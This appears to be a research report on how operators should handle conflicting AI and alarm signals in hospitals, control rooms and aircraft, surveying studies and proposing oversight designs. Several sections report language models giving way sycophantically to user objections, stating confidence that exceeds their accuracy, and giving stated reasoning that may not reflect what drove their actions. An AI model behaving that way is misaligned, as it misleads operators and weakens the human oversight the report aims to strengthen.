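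In one department, radiographers sent knee X-rays to an AI that marked the image with arrows and graded osteoarthritis within 25 seconds. The other department used an AI in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each image without knowing each other's result. Unlike a lone operator on a night shift, staff there already worked in a system that expected competent readers to disagree sometimes, which may have made it easier to deal with an AI that contradicted them.

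How much a contradiction matters also depends on what the hospital uses the AI for. Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen (2026) followed early work with an AI for brain scans at a Danish hospital that treats acute strokes. The hospital explored using it to support triage and direct attention during imaging, not as a diagnostic authority. If an AI in this role marks an area that the radiologist considers normal, the radiologist has another area to check rather than a competing diagnosis to refute. The fieldwork covered pilots and preparation, so it can't show whether staff kept the AI to this role in daily use.

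### Is a second look worth the delay?

When an AI contradicts a physician, a second look improves care only if it corrects more errors than it creates and the net benefit outweighs the harm from delay. Suppose an AI contradicts physicians in 100 cases, and their original plan was wrong in 40 of them. After a second look, they correct 15 of the wrong plans but abandon five of the right ones, so ten more of the 100 patients get the right treatment. The second looks are worthwhile if the delay harms the average patient less than a tenth as much as a wrong plan would. If the physicians abandoned as many right plans as they corrected wrong ones, there would be no benefit to offset the delay.

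The delay matters much more during an emergency call than in intensive care. The sepsis physicians were choosing a treatment for the next four hours, so two more minutes of thought would take less than 1% of that time. In the dispatcher trial, two more minutes would have more than doubled the average time to recognition. The sepsis results are therefore some reason to welcome contradictions from an AI model in intensive care, but no reason to pause over one during an emergency call.

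The sepsis cases had no deadline, no alarms and no patient who could get worse while the physician was thinking. Physicians knew they were in a study, and each saw the AI's advice on only three to five cases. Second-guessing may be useful the first few times an AI contradicts a physician but fade after a hundred contradictions, especially if most of them turn out to be wrong, as most of the dispatchers' alerts did.

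Besides leaving out the main drawback of hesitating, written cases could underestimate the benefit of a second look. A physician at the bedside can examine the patient again, repeat a blood pressure measurement or call the laboratory. In the experiment, a physician who had doubts could only reread the same description. Many participants said information such as a bedside assessment would have helped them decide.

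Researchers could use simulated patients who get worse while the physician decides and who can be examined again. The researchers would record each physician's plan and confidence before and after the AI's advice, along with the time taken. This would show whether physicians lose confidence mainly when they are wrong, and whether any gain in accuracy is worth the delay.

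## What happens when several AI outputs disagree?

The physicians and dispatchers in those studies dealt with one AI at a time. An operator may also get conflicting answers from two AI models, or from one model that she asks twice. A conventional alarm has a documented priority and a fixed trigger, so the same pressure reading sets it off every time. If the night operator's adviser were a language model, a system that composes text from patterns in its training data, it might answer the same question differently the second time, or change its answer when she argued with it.

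### Asking the same model twice

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system and ran each task five times with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model ordered something in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28 the code, dose or laboratory measurement it recorded differed between runs.

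With almost no randomness, the larger model's orders still differed in 11 of 21 tasks and the smaller model's in three of 20. Both models performed poorly, passing at most 31% of runs, and Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that their rates don't generalise. Larger models making simpler choices seem much more consistent. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), researchers gave 12 models each clinical decision ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases.

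Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of software that removes personal details from medical notes, explains that cloud services run a model on varying hardware, where tiny rounding differences can change one word, which can change everything after it.

An AI answer that stays the same when the question is repeated isn't necessarily safe to follow. The physicians in the clinical decision study often disagreed strongly, but the models' answers did not vary more in the cases that divided the physicians. If the night operator asks again and gets the same answer, she has learned very little about whether it is right, though a different answer would show her that the first was unstable.

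### Confidence that doesn't track accuracy

An operator could ask each model how sure it is, though its stated confidence may be too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering systems from six laboratories. OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model stated confidence close to its actual accuracy when the evidence was easy to find. The exact gaps depend on the scoring method, but confident wrong answers remained common under every method the researchers tried.

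An operator can't correct for a model's overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount, because the degree of overconfidence varies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. An operator with two contradictory signals probably has a hard case, where stated confidence is most likely to mislead her.

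Comparing two models' confidence is no better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, guessing an author's age. In five of them, stated confidence carried no useful information about which answers were right, though average confidence differed a lot between models. If the pattern holds for other tasks, an operator who follows the more confident of two models may be following the one that always sounds more confident.

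### A model that gives way

A language model may also change its answer because the operator objects. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model moves towards the user's view without good reason. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured the effect of an objection by replaying the same question and first answer to eleven frontier models, with and without a line of objection, and comparing how often the answer flipped.

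A model that changes its answer when a user disagrees may be deferring to the user or correcting a mistake, and a single flip rate would count both as sycophancy. Two Anthropic models differed in this way on arithmetic problems, where the right answer is known. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 68 to 75 percentage points more often than without the objection. It was about 16 points more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one, and it changed its answer 98% of the time when its reply showed no working. Sonnet 4.6 mostly redid the calculation and was 51 points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a correct one.

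Huang and Zhang also replaced Sonnet 4.6's first answer with a full worked solution that was either correct or contained one planted error. Under two kinds of challenge, the model abandoned the correct solution in 6% and 4% of replies, and the faulty one in 57% and 38%.

These rates determine how strongly the model's agreement supports the operator's view. Suppose the night operator tells her AI adviser that the pressure is real, and it changes its answer to agree. If it does this 57% of the time when she is right and 6% when she is wrong, its agreement is good evidence that she is right, with a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If it does this 75% of the time when she is right and 90% when she is wrong, the ratio is about 0.8, so its agreement makes it slightly less likely that she is right. A polite reply saying that she has a point doesn't show her which case applies.

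She can't rely on a model's general reputation for firmness either. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini moved 38 points when the user stated the opposite view but only 5 when the user mildly disputed the answer. Haiku 4.5 moved more when the user disputed the answer (22 points) than when the user stated the opposite view (13). Opus 5 hardly moved. Across the models, the effect of an objection was nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's repeated answers were close to evenly split. Those are also the questions over which an operator is most likely to argue with her adviser. Objections also pushed many of the models towards answering "no" however the researchers phrased the question, so "Is it safe to continue?" and "Is it dangerous to continue?" might both get a "no".

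Studies disagree about whether a bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", helps. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), empty challenges lead models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a challenge can prompt a model to correct itself if it can reason at some length before answering. That would fit the difference between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and it suggests that an operator who demands a one-word reply gets a less trustworthy answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a wrong opinion repeated over several rounds flipped more answers than one stated once, in all three models tested.

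### Three advisers, or five

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested online whether having more AI advisers helps people make decisions. The 348 participants predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Each participant made an initial prediction, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and then made a final decision. The advisers were simple decision trees, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by the language model GPT-4o.

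People were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, for example, average accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

Whether the AI advisers agreed with each other mattered more than how many there were. The table covers cases in which the participant's first prediction differed from the majority prediction of three AIs.

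| Task | Switched to a correct majority: all three agreed | Switched to a correct majority: one dissented | Kept own correct answer: all three wrong | Kept own correct answer: two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimous AI advisers persuaded people to give up both wrong and right answers. One participant wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along." A single dissenting adviser roughly halved both effects. When five advisers split three to two, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, and their confidence fell significantly in two of the three tasks. Some of the sepsis physicians had complained about the same thing when an AI gave them opposing options.

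Tsuchiya and Baba then gave three advisers faces, names and a conversational style, but this made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. A second opinion from a real colleague is very different, because the colleague might have examined the patient or read a different gauge.

### Agreement persuades, disagreement doesn't register

In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, unanimous advisers were more accurate than divided ones, so following them made some sense. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed this link between agreement and accuracy in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a preregistered online study. In it, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The model had assessed each car three times: from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict and half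 saw all three. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed.

| | Followed correct advice: combined verdict only | Followed correct advice: all three shown | Overrode wrong advice: combined verdict only | Overrode wrong advice: all three shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and specifications agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
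| They disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed the advice more when they saw agreement, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing disagreement had no effect. Both agreement and disagreement were uninformative here, so ignoring disagreement was sensible. The participants couldn't have known that, though, because they got no feedback and nobody told them what a disagreement meant.

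Following the AI more often still raised accuracy by 3.8 points in the cases of agreement, because the AI was right more often than the participants. Even the best-performing group, which also saw written explanations, was right only 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% it would have scored by always copying the combined verdict.

This differs from an older result by Lu and colleagues, who found, as Mishra and colleagues describe it, that a disagreeing second opinion made people rely less on an AI, whether or not the AI was right. The results may differ because Lu's second opinion left the disagreement unresolved, whereas the car buyers also saw a combined verdict that appeared to resolve it.

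People do seem to notice when a single answer contradicts itself. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants relied less on inconsistent answers than on consistent ones, though they still relied on the inconsistent ones about 62% of the time. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones, perhaps because people could check something besides the model's own reasoning.

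Neither the panel experiment nor the car experiment put participants under time pressure, and Mishra and colleagues made people look at each car for at least 20 seconds. Neither study used decision time as a measure, so they can't show whether conflicting AI answers cause hesitation that would matter in a control room. The drop in confidence after a three-to-two split makes such hesitation plausible.

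### Blaming the wrong adviser

One experiment with several AI advisers did limit decision time. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game in a laboratory with two advisers. One recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and the other recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's. Both recommendations drew on the same five aircraft. Players had 30 seconds for each decision. Each game lasted up to seven minutes, and players saw their final score at the end.

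Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence and less on the timing of the attack. Sending defenders late and a few at a time worked best, but the defence adviser's pattern was to send them immediately and in a batch. Players who had attacked early mostly kept doing so after a good game. After a bad game, they often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defence, and so changed the part of the plan that had contributed less to the loss.

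Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution. They infer blame from what players changed, but a player who holds back attackers may be keeping a reserve for defence, which is a reasonable response to losing a carrier. The two advisers were also game-playing programs with separate jobs, not language models giving rival answers to one question. Still, the difficulty of assigning blame is general. If a plant had one AI advising on the feed and another on the cooling, and a batch turned out spoiled six hours later, the night operator would have dozens of decisions that might have caused it and only one result to judge them by. She could easily lose trust in the adviser that had been right.

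### Would a vote settle it?

A vote among models, or a third model as tie-breaker, works well if the models make different mistakes, but several measurements suggest that they often make the same ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although picking that model requires knowing in advance that it is the best. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but no vote could identify which one.

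Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If the models' errors are about the same size, averaging their three forecasts gives about the same accuracy as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent number is about 2.1.

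Newer models don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that were more accurate, and between models that shared a developer or architecture. If two models disagree, a tie-breaker from the same company as one of them may therefore share that model's errors, so its agreement may add little independent evidence.

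Shared errors lower the accuracy of unanimous answers more than the overall accuracy of majority votes. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. In the first column below, their errors are independent. In the second, all three answer the same one question in 20 wrongly, and their other errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
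| Majority is right | 90% | 89% |
| All three agree | 52% | 62% |
| Wrong when all three agree | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| Majority wrong when they split | 20% | 16% |

Plant staff who checked only the majority's overall accuracy would hardly notice the shared errors. But the operator would see unanimous advice more often, and it would be wrong almost six times as often. Both online experiments showed that people are least likely to question unanimous advice.

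Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence. In interviews for *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), people who saw ten outputs for one prompt treated the overlap between them as confirmation. Outputs from one model share the same training, so they can all contain the same mistake. For the night operator, a technician reading a separate gauge on the vessel would be a far better tie-breaker than a third model reading the same screen.

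### A split as a warning

Disagreement between models is still a useful sign that a case is hard. In the Colombian study, errors were concentrated in the questions that some models got right and others got wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite similar findings from research on empathy detection, where models disagreed on the examples that human annotators were unsure about. Asking one model repeatedly does not give the same warning, since its answers did not become more varied in the cases that divided physicians.

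In the invented example with shared errors, the majority is nearly twice as likely to be wrong after a split as after a unanimous answer. An operator who checked every split would check 38% of cases and catch just over half of the majority's mistakes, provided her checks were always right. She would get no warning of the other mistakes, because all three models would agree on the wrong answer.

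## How should a system show which output is to be followed?

Designers can decide what the operator sees when signals disagree, though they can't prevent every disagreement. Regulators require some of the measures below on aircraft, and researchers have tested a few others in experiments. Hardly any of this evidence comes from control rooms with an AI adviser, so applying it to the night operator takes some guesswork.

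### One command at a time

A crew can't follow two spoken commands at once, so designers rank them. Under FAA guidance, time-critical warnings normally come first, followed by other warnings, cautions and advisories. Only one alert should sound at a time, and a more urgent alert must interrupt it if waiting would delay the crew's response. The interrupted alert may sound again if its cause is still there.

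Suppose a crew gets a TCAS instruction to descend and then a terrain warning to pull up. The crew should hear only "pull up", because terrain and stall warnings take priority over TCAS. On most airliners, warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift, also take priority. This order makes sense even if TCAS is the more reliable system. If both warnings are correct, the ground will be in the way, whereas the other aircraft may pass clear or its crew may avoid the collision.

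Ranking alerts can hide a hazard. When a terrain warning interrupts a traffic alert, the other aircraft is still there while the crew pull up. The FAA therefore requires another effective way of showing an interrupted alert if missing it would affect safety. The right order can also change during a flight, so the FAA asks manufacturers to document and evaluate their ranking within each alert category. The guidance draws on experience in certifying aircraft, which can show that a ranking is workable but not that it is the best one.

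Ranking different hazards doesn't settle what to do when two systems watch for the same one. Kuchar set out three ways to run such systems and three ways to present their instructions, which makes nine possible combinations:

| Design choice | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Running the systems** | | |
| Run both at once | Each may catch a hazard the other misses | If only one alerts, the operator needs a basis for deciding which to believe |
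| Switch one off in some phases | Fewer simultaneous alerts | The threat level may jump at the changeover |
| Give each system its own hazards | Each can specialise | They may command different manoeuvres for different hazards |
| **Presenting instructions** | | |
| Use the same form for both | Simple for the operator | The operator can't tell which system is the source |
| One shows status, the other gives commands | No competing commands | The operator needs training to interpret the extra output |
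| Both give commands | The systems stay independent | They can contradict each other, so they need a ranking |

Kuchar offered these as options for further research and had little data on how well they worked. One of the two terrain warning systems reports status and the other gives commands, and the same split looks suitable for the chemical plant. The alarm would give the command and the AI adviser would describe the state of the process, so the operator would not have to treat "shut down" and "continue" as rival orders.

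### Information, advice or command

Operators also need to know whether they may decline what a message tells them to do. The FAA (2022) rule on alerts reserves red for warnings and amber or yellow for cautions, and allows any colour except red or green for advisories. Neither the colours nor the alert levels show whether the crew have a choice. A plant could add a label to each message, such as "Command: shut down" or "Advice: continue". The label won't help if the wording after it is vague, as with the old TCAS command "adjust vertical speed", which some pilots obeyed in the wrong direction. It will also lose its meaning if managers routinely blame staff for rejecting "advice".

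No one seems to have tested these labels directly, but a chess experiment compared signals that only draw attention with signals that prescribe an action. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes how about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 titled masters, played full games. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at some critical moments. In others, it flagged those moments as important but suggested no move. In the rest, the players had no help.

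Players did better overall both when the AI recommended a move and when it only signalled that the moment was critical. They made the best immediate moves when the AI recommended one, but in the moves that followed they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Signalling only that the moment was critical improved the immediate move less, but also led to better play afterwards. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from this signal alone, while less experienced players gained less from it.

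A player who copies a move without understanding it may end up in a position they haven't planned for. Similarly, an operator who slows the feed because an adviser recommends it may not know how to manage the process afterwards. This matters less for a complete shutdown if the plant has a procedure for what comes next.

The AI's chess advice was highly accurate, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people handle bad advice. The researchers recommend prescribing an action when speed matters more than reflection, as in collision avoidance. When there are a few minutes to spare, drawing an expert's attention may be better. The sepsis experiment gives some reason for caution, though, because physicians did slightly better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid.

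### Disagreements and dead sources

The disagreement message disappeared from the captain's display on West Air Sweden 294 when he needed it. A system should keep such a message on the screen for as long as the disagreement matters, but it shouldn't announce every small difference. In the earlier invented example, two working alarms contradicted each other in 140 of 1,000 situations. Announcing all of these would give the operator more needless alerts.

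Designers can reduce this problem by setting a minimum size and duration for a disagreement, though this adds some delay. On that aircraft, for example, raising the threshold from 4 to 8 degrees would have delayed the message by about 0.7 seconds.

Telling people only that signals disagree may not change what they do. In the used-car experiment, showing people that an AI's separate assessments conflicted did not change how often they followed its verdict. A more useful message would name the two sources and a check that could show which is right, such as "Sensor 4 high, adviser estimates normal pressure. Read the vessel gauge."

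A system should also show when one of its sources has stopped working. The FAA rule requires an alert to disappear when the condition that triggered it no longer exists. On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers had rejected the airflow readings. A message such as "stall warning unavailable" would have distinguished a stall that had ended from one the system could no longer detect. The FAA already requires the flight deck to show clearly when the crew have suppressed an alert.

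Aircraft displays use failure flags to mark readings that are missing or invalid. Deciding how to use these flags takes some work. FAA papers describe a joint team of aviation authorities that held 15 meetings and focused first on the flags on pilots' main displays. According to the FAA's guidance, the crew should be alerted when a system's only sensor fails, but may not need to know when one of several fails.

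An AI model can be unreliable even when all its sensors work, because the plant may be in a state that is new to the model. In *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, Khan, Tumrani and colleagues (2026) review digital twins, which are computer models of workers and their plant that continuously update from live data. They propose that a digital twin should have defined validity limits and switch to a safe or reduced mode when its confidence is too low. They note that nobody has yet validated their criteria as an industry standard.

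For the night operator, this could mean that the adviser withdraws its recommendation and shows "No advice: the model has not been tested during start-up." She shouldn't have to notice for herself that the advice has become worse, since few physicians in the heart-sound study mentioned a decline without being asked. Validity limits can't cover every case, though, because every reading might be within its normal range while the combination is new.

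### Shared inputs and visible reasons

The Aeroperú crew asked a controller for their altitude without knowing that his figure came from their own blocked sensors. If the controller's screen had marked the altitude "reported by aircraft" and the ground speed "measured by radar", he could have told the crew which figure was an independent check. Similarly, the plant's screen could show that the AI adviser and the alarm both use sensor 4.

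An operator who overlooks shared inputs may count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake, known as correlation neglect. In the model, a person who correctly separates the AI's new information from what they already know always adds something to the decision. But if the person ignores the overlap, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with the person's help. When most of the information is shared, this happens as soon as the AI is more capable than the person. This result is a good theoretical reason to show operators which inputs are shared, though it doesn't prove that they would use the information correctly. A list of inputs also won't reveal errors that two AI models share because of similar training.

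Showing the criterion behind an alert can help people understand the alert, provided the display shows what the alert uses. In Pritchett's experiment, subjects' reactions matched an unfamiliar alert's criterion more closely when they could see that criterion. However, pilots in the parallel-approach simulator obeyed TCAS less when they could see the other aircraft's approach path, which TCAS didn't use. For a pressure alarm, the screen could show the reading and the limit, and add the rate of rise only if it helps trigger the alarm.

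van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on showing people what automation is doing and why. In six of these, participants had to judge proposals from the automation. Three found that more information helped people to accept good proposals and reject bad ones, and none of the six found a change in workload. The effects on speed were mixed, with faster responses in two experiments, slower ones in another and no difference in a fourth.

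Where the information appears may matter too. In one set of experiments, licensed nuclear operators responded faster, noticed more problems and reported less workload when the display showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled. In a later experiment, automation ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activity, and the operators noticed fewer problems and made fewer checks. The automation differed between the experiments, so the separate screens may not have been the cause. But operators who were watching the automation may have had less time to watch the plant.

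Most of the review's evidence comes from people with no professional experience of the task, who took part in 12 of the 17 experiments. Timing could also matter more in real work. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) warns that badly timed or overly technical explanations can add to the load on a ship's crew. With two minutes left, the night operator probably needs one line of explanation and a way to open the rest.

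### Removing what the operator is looking at

These messages are useless if the operator never looks at them. In the robot experiment described earlier, most participants kept watching the video and missed the low-battery warning. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) tested whether briefly removing the video would help.

In one experiment, 23 French defence staff were randomly assigned to two groups, which did the same mission with the same robot. When the battery failed, one group received only the ordinary alerts. For the other group, the video disappeared for one second, then an explanation of the robot's behaviour appeared in its place for three seconds and stayed over the returning video for three more. The robot stood still during these seven seconds.

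| After the battery failure | Ordinary alerts (12 people) | Video removed (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept trying to identify the target | 8 | 1 |
| Viewing time spent on the video | 91% | 60% |
| Average number of screen areas viewed | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level | 11.5 beats a minute | 1.6 beats a minute |

All 11 people in the second group noticed the failure and understood why the robot was turning back. The one who carried on chose to because they thought there was enough power left. If removing the video had made no difference, a gap this large between the groups would arise by chance only about 1% of the time (p = 0.009 in Fisher's exact test), but the groups were too small to show precisely how well the method works.

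The experiment also can't show which part of the method helped most, because the participants lost the video, received an explanation where they were already looking, and no longer had a moving robot to steer. A third group that saw the explanation over an uninterrupted video would have helped separate these effects. However, nine of the 11 participants looked at another part of the screen during the first second, before the explanation appeared, and five of them looked at the battery gauge. This suggests that removing the video helped free their attention.

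Removing information can't stop people from knowingly taking a risk. Dehais and colleagues mention an earlier flight simulator study in which two of 13 pilots continued to land after a similar intervention, although they knew of the danger. The method could also be dangerous if it hid something the operator needed, especially since an aircraft, unlike a ground robot, can't stop while its operator reads a message. Dehais and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a last resort, in highly hazardous situations where ordinary alerts have failed. At the plant, it would be safer to cover a trend chart for a second than the controls for the feed valve.

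### Handing over control

If the operator decides to step in, everyone involved needs to know who has control, because otherwise each party may expect the other to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, recommends making every transfer of authority explicit. The system should record who was in control, when this changed, what information supported the change and whether the recipient took over.

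On the USS John S. McCain, the transfer of speed control could have begun with a message to the helmsman and lee helmsman listing the controls about to be transferred. The lee helmsman would have accepted only speed control, and the helmsman would have kept the steering. The system should leave control where it is until the recipient accepts.

Requiring agreement before control is transferred doesn't work if the person in control has collapsed or their station has failed. Someone else must then be able to take over without agreement, and both stations should clearly show the takeover. Airbus sidesticks signal it with a voice message and a light. People can also start to acknowledge transfers by reflex. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.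 It is therefore better to ask for confirmation only when a transfer matters.

When a machine hands control to a person, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends showing the current state, the hazard, the task in progress, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. The time left is especially important because the operator may need 30 seconds to understand the situation and have only ten. In that case, the machine should move to a safe state, if there is one, instead of handing over control.

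### If nobody decides in time

A system also needs a default for when the operator doesn't answer. At the chemical plant, the process keeps running if nobody acts, so having no default has the same effect as following the adviser. A better design would show a countdown and then shut the process down automatically. Suppose the pressure could become dangerous after 120 seconds, and the process takes 20 seconds to respond once the feed valve closes. With a ten-second margin, the countdown can last at most 90 seconds.

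*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a design for AI agents that carry out long research projects. The software never approves a high-risk action automatically, however much autonomy the user has granted. This works well for research software, which can usually wait for an answer without doing harm. In a running plant, the equivalent rule would be that the system never carries out a risky proposal just because the operator hasn't responded, but may move to a safe state after a set time.

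An operator who doesn't respond may be dealing with another alarm, in which case a hazard may be more likely than usual. This is another reason to favour a safe default.

A countdown to a default action should help most with decision inertia, because staff can no longer put off the outcome indefinitely by deliberating. But if it starts several times a night without good reason, they may learn to cancel it out of habit. They may also let it run out when a decision is difficult, which is tolerable if the default action only loses some production, but not if the action itself can cause harm.

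### What an AI adviser's message should contain

An AI adviser's message should let the operator see what she is free to do, why the adviser disagrees and how she could find out who is right. For the night operator, it could look like this, with the invented record from the start of the report:

| Part of the message | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Status | Advice only. The shutdown procedure still applies. |
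| Recommendation | Continue. Sensor 4 has probably failed. |
| Evidence | Steady flow, slow rise in temperature. Same pressure sensor as the alarm. |
| Uncertainty | In 95 past cases like this, the pressure was really high in 5. |
| What would change the answer | A high reading on the separate vessel gauge. |
| Time left | 90 seconds, then automatic shutdown. |

When the adviser recommends continuing, showing the operator how many cases with that advice were dangerous is more useful than quoting the adviser's overall accuracy of 95%. The overall figure hides the real events that the adviser missed. Showing the number of dangerous cases is also better than asking a language model how confident it is, since its answer often doesn't match its accuracy.

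The line stating what would change the adviser's recommendation should direct the operator to a check that can distinguish between the two explanations, which rechecking the temperature can't do. Designers can test the line by giving the adviser the high gauge reading. If the adviser still recommends continuing, the message is wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking the person a similar question, such as "what evidence would change your mind?", and having people record their own view before they see the AI's. They don't test either suggestion in their paper, and judging first didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound study. Such a question may be worth asking before a shift or during a slow decision, but probably not when there are 90 seconds left.

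A language model shouldn't write the whole message. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an AI's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. Ordinary software could fill in the status, inputs, past record and time left, and the model could phrase the explanation. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) similarly recommends that language models in industry rely on verified models and uncertainty estimates rather than make physical decisions on their own.

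The operator's answer also has to apply to the message she read. Suppose she presses "accept" just as the recommendation changes from continuing to opening a relief valve. *Research-Native by Construction* prevents her answer from being applied to the new recommendation by giving each set of choices its own identity and rejecting an answer that belongs to a different set. At the plant, the screen would then prompt her again, ideally with the change highlighted.

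### What European rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this means overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene or override the system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

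EASA has proposed detailed specifications for aviation in response to the part of the Act that includes Article 14, but they are not yet in force. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA published the proposal in November 2025 and comments closed in March 2026. In September 2026, EASA was still preparing its responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

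| | Article 14 of the AI Act | EASA's aviation proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | High-risk AI systems | AI that assists people or works with them in aviation |
| Human role | Can monitor, intervene, override, reverse and disregard | Clear role, with training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery |
| Understanding the output | Overseer can interpret it and is alert to automation bias | Information on function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, suited to the situation |
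| Legal status | Law | Proposal |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | No date yet |

The aviation column's entries on the human role and on understanding the output come from EASA's 2026 account of its approach. EASA also warns there that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation trade press article, quotes EASA's description of a scheme that classifies AI systems by level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. A system that only makes recommendations would therefore face different requirements from one that can move a valve.

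Article 14 gives people the power to override an AI but doesn't specify which signal to follow, or what should happen if the overseer doesn't respond. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require of them at each decision. A plant could give its night operator an override button and still leave her with two contradictory instructions and no default.

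### A worked table for the night shift

Now suppose the plant also has an interlock, a separate safety device that closes the feed valve if at least two of its own three pressure sensors read above a fixed limit. The alarm uses a fourth sensor and a lower limit. The adviser can't operate any equipment. A shutdown leaves the process safe, and restarting needs the supervisor's approval.

| Disagreement | Who may act | Who may veto | What the screen says | Default when time runs out |
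|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock trips, adviser or operator wants to continue | Interlock | Nobody | "Command: shutdown in progress. Do not restart." | Plant stays shut down |
| Alarm calls for shutdown, adviser recommends continuing | Operator | Operator, if the vessel gauge reads normal | "Command: shut down within 90 seconds. Adviser disagrees. Check vessel gauge." | Automatic shutdown |
| No alarm, adviser recommends shutdown, operator wants to continue | Operator | Supervisor | "Advice: shut down. No alarm. Interlock working." | Process continues and the system calls the supervisor |
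| No alarm, adviser recommends continuing, operator wants to shut down | Operator | Nobody | "Advice: continue. You may shut down at any time." | Process continues |
| Interlock has lost two sensors, adviser recommends continuing | Operator | Nobody | "Command: shut down. Interlock unavailable." | Automatic shutdown by a separate timer |
| Alarm calls for shutdown, adviser is outside its tested conditions, operator wants to continue | Operator | Operator, if the vessel gauge reads normal | "Command: shut down within 90 seconds. No AI advice available." | Automatic shutdown |

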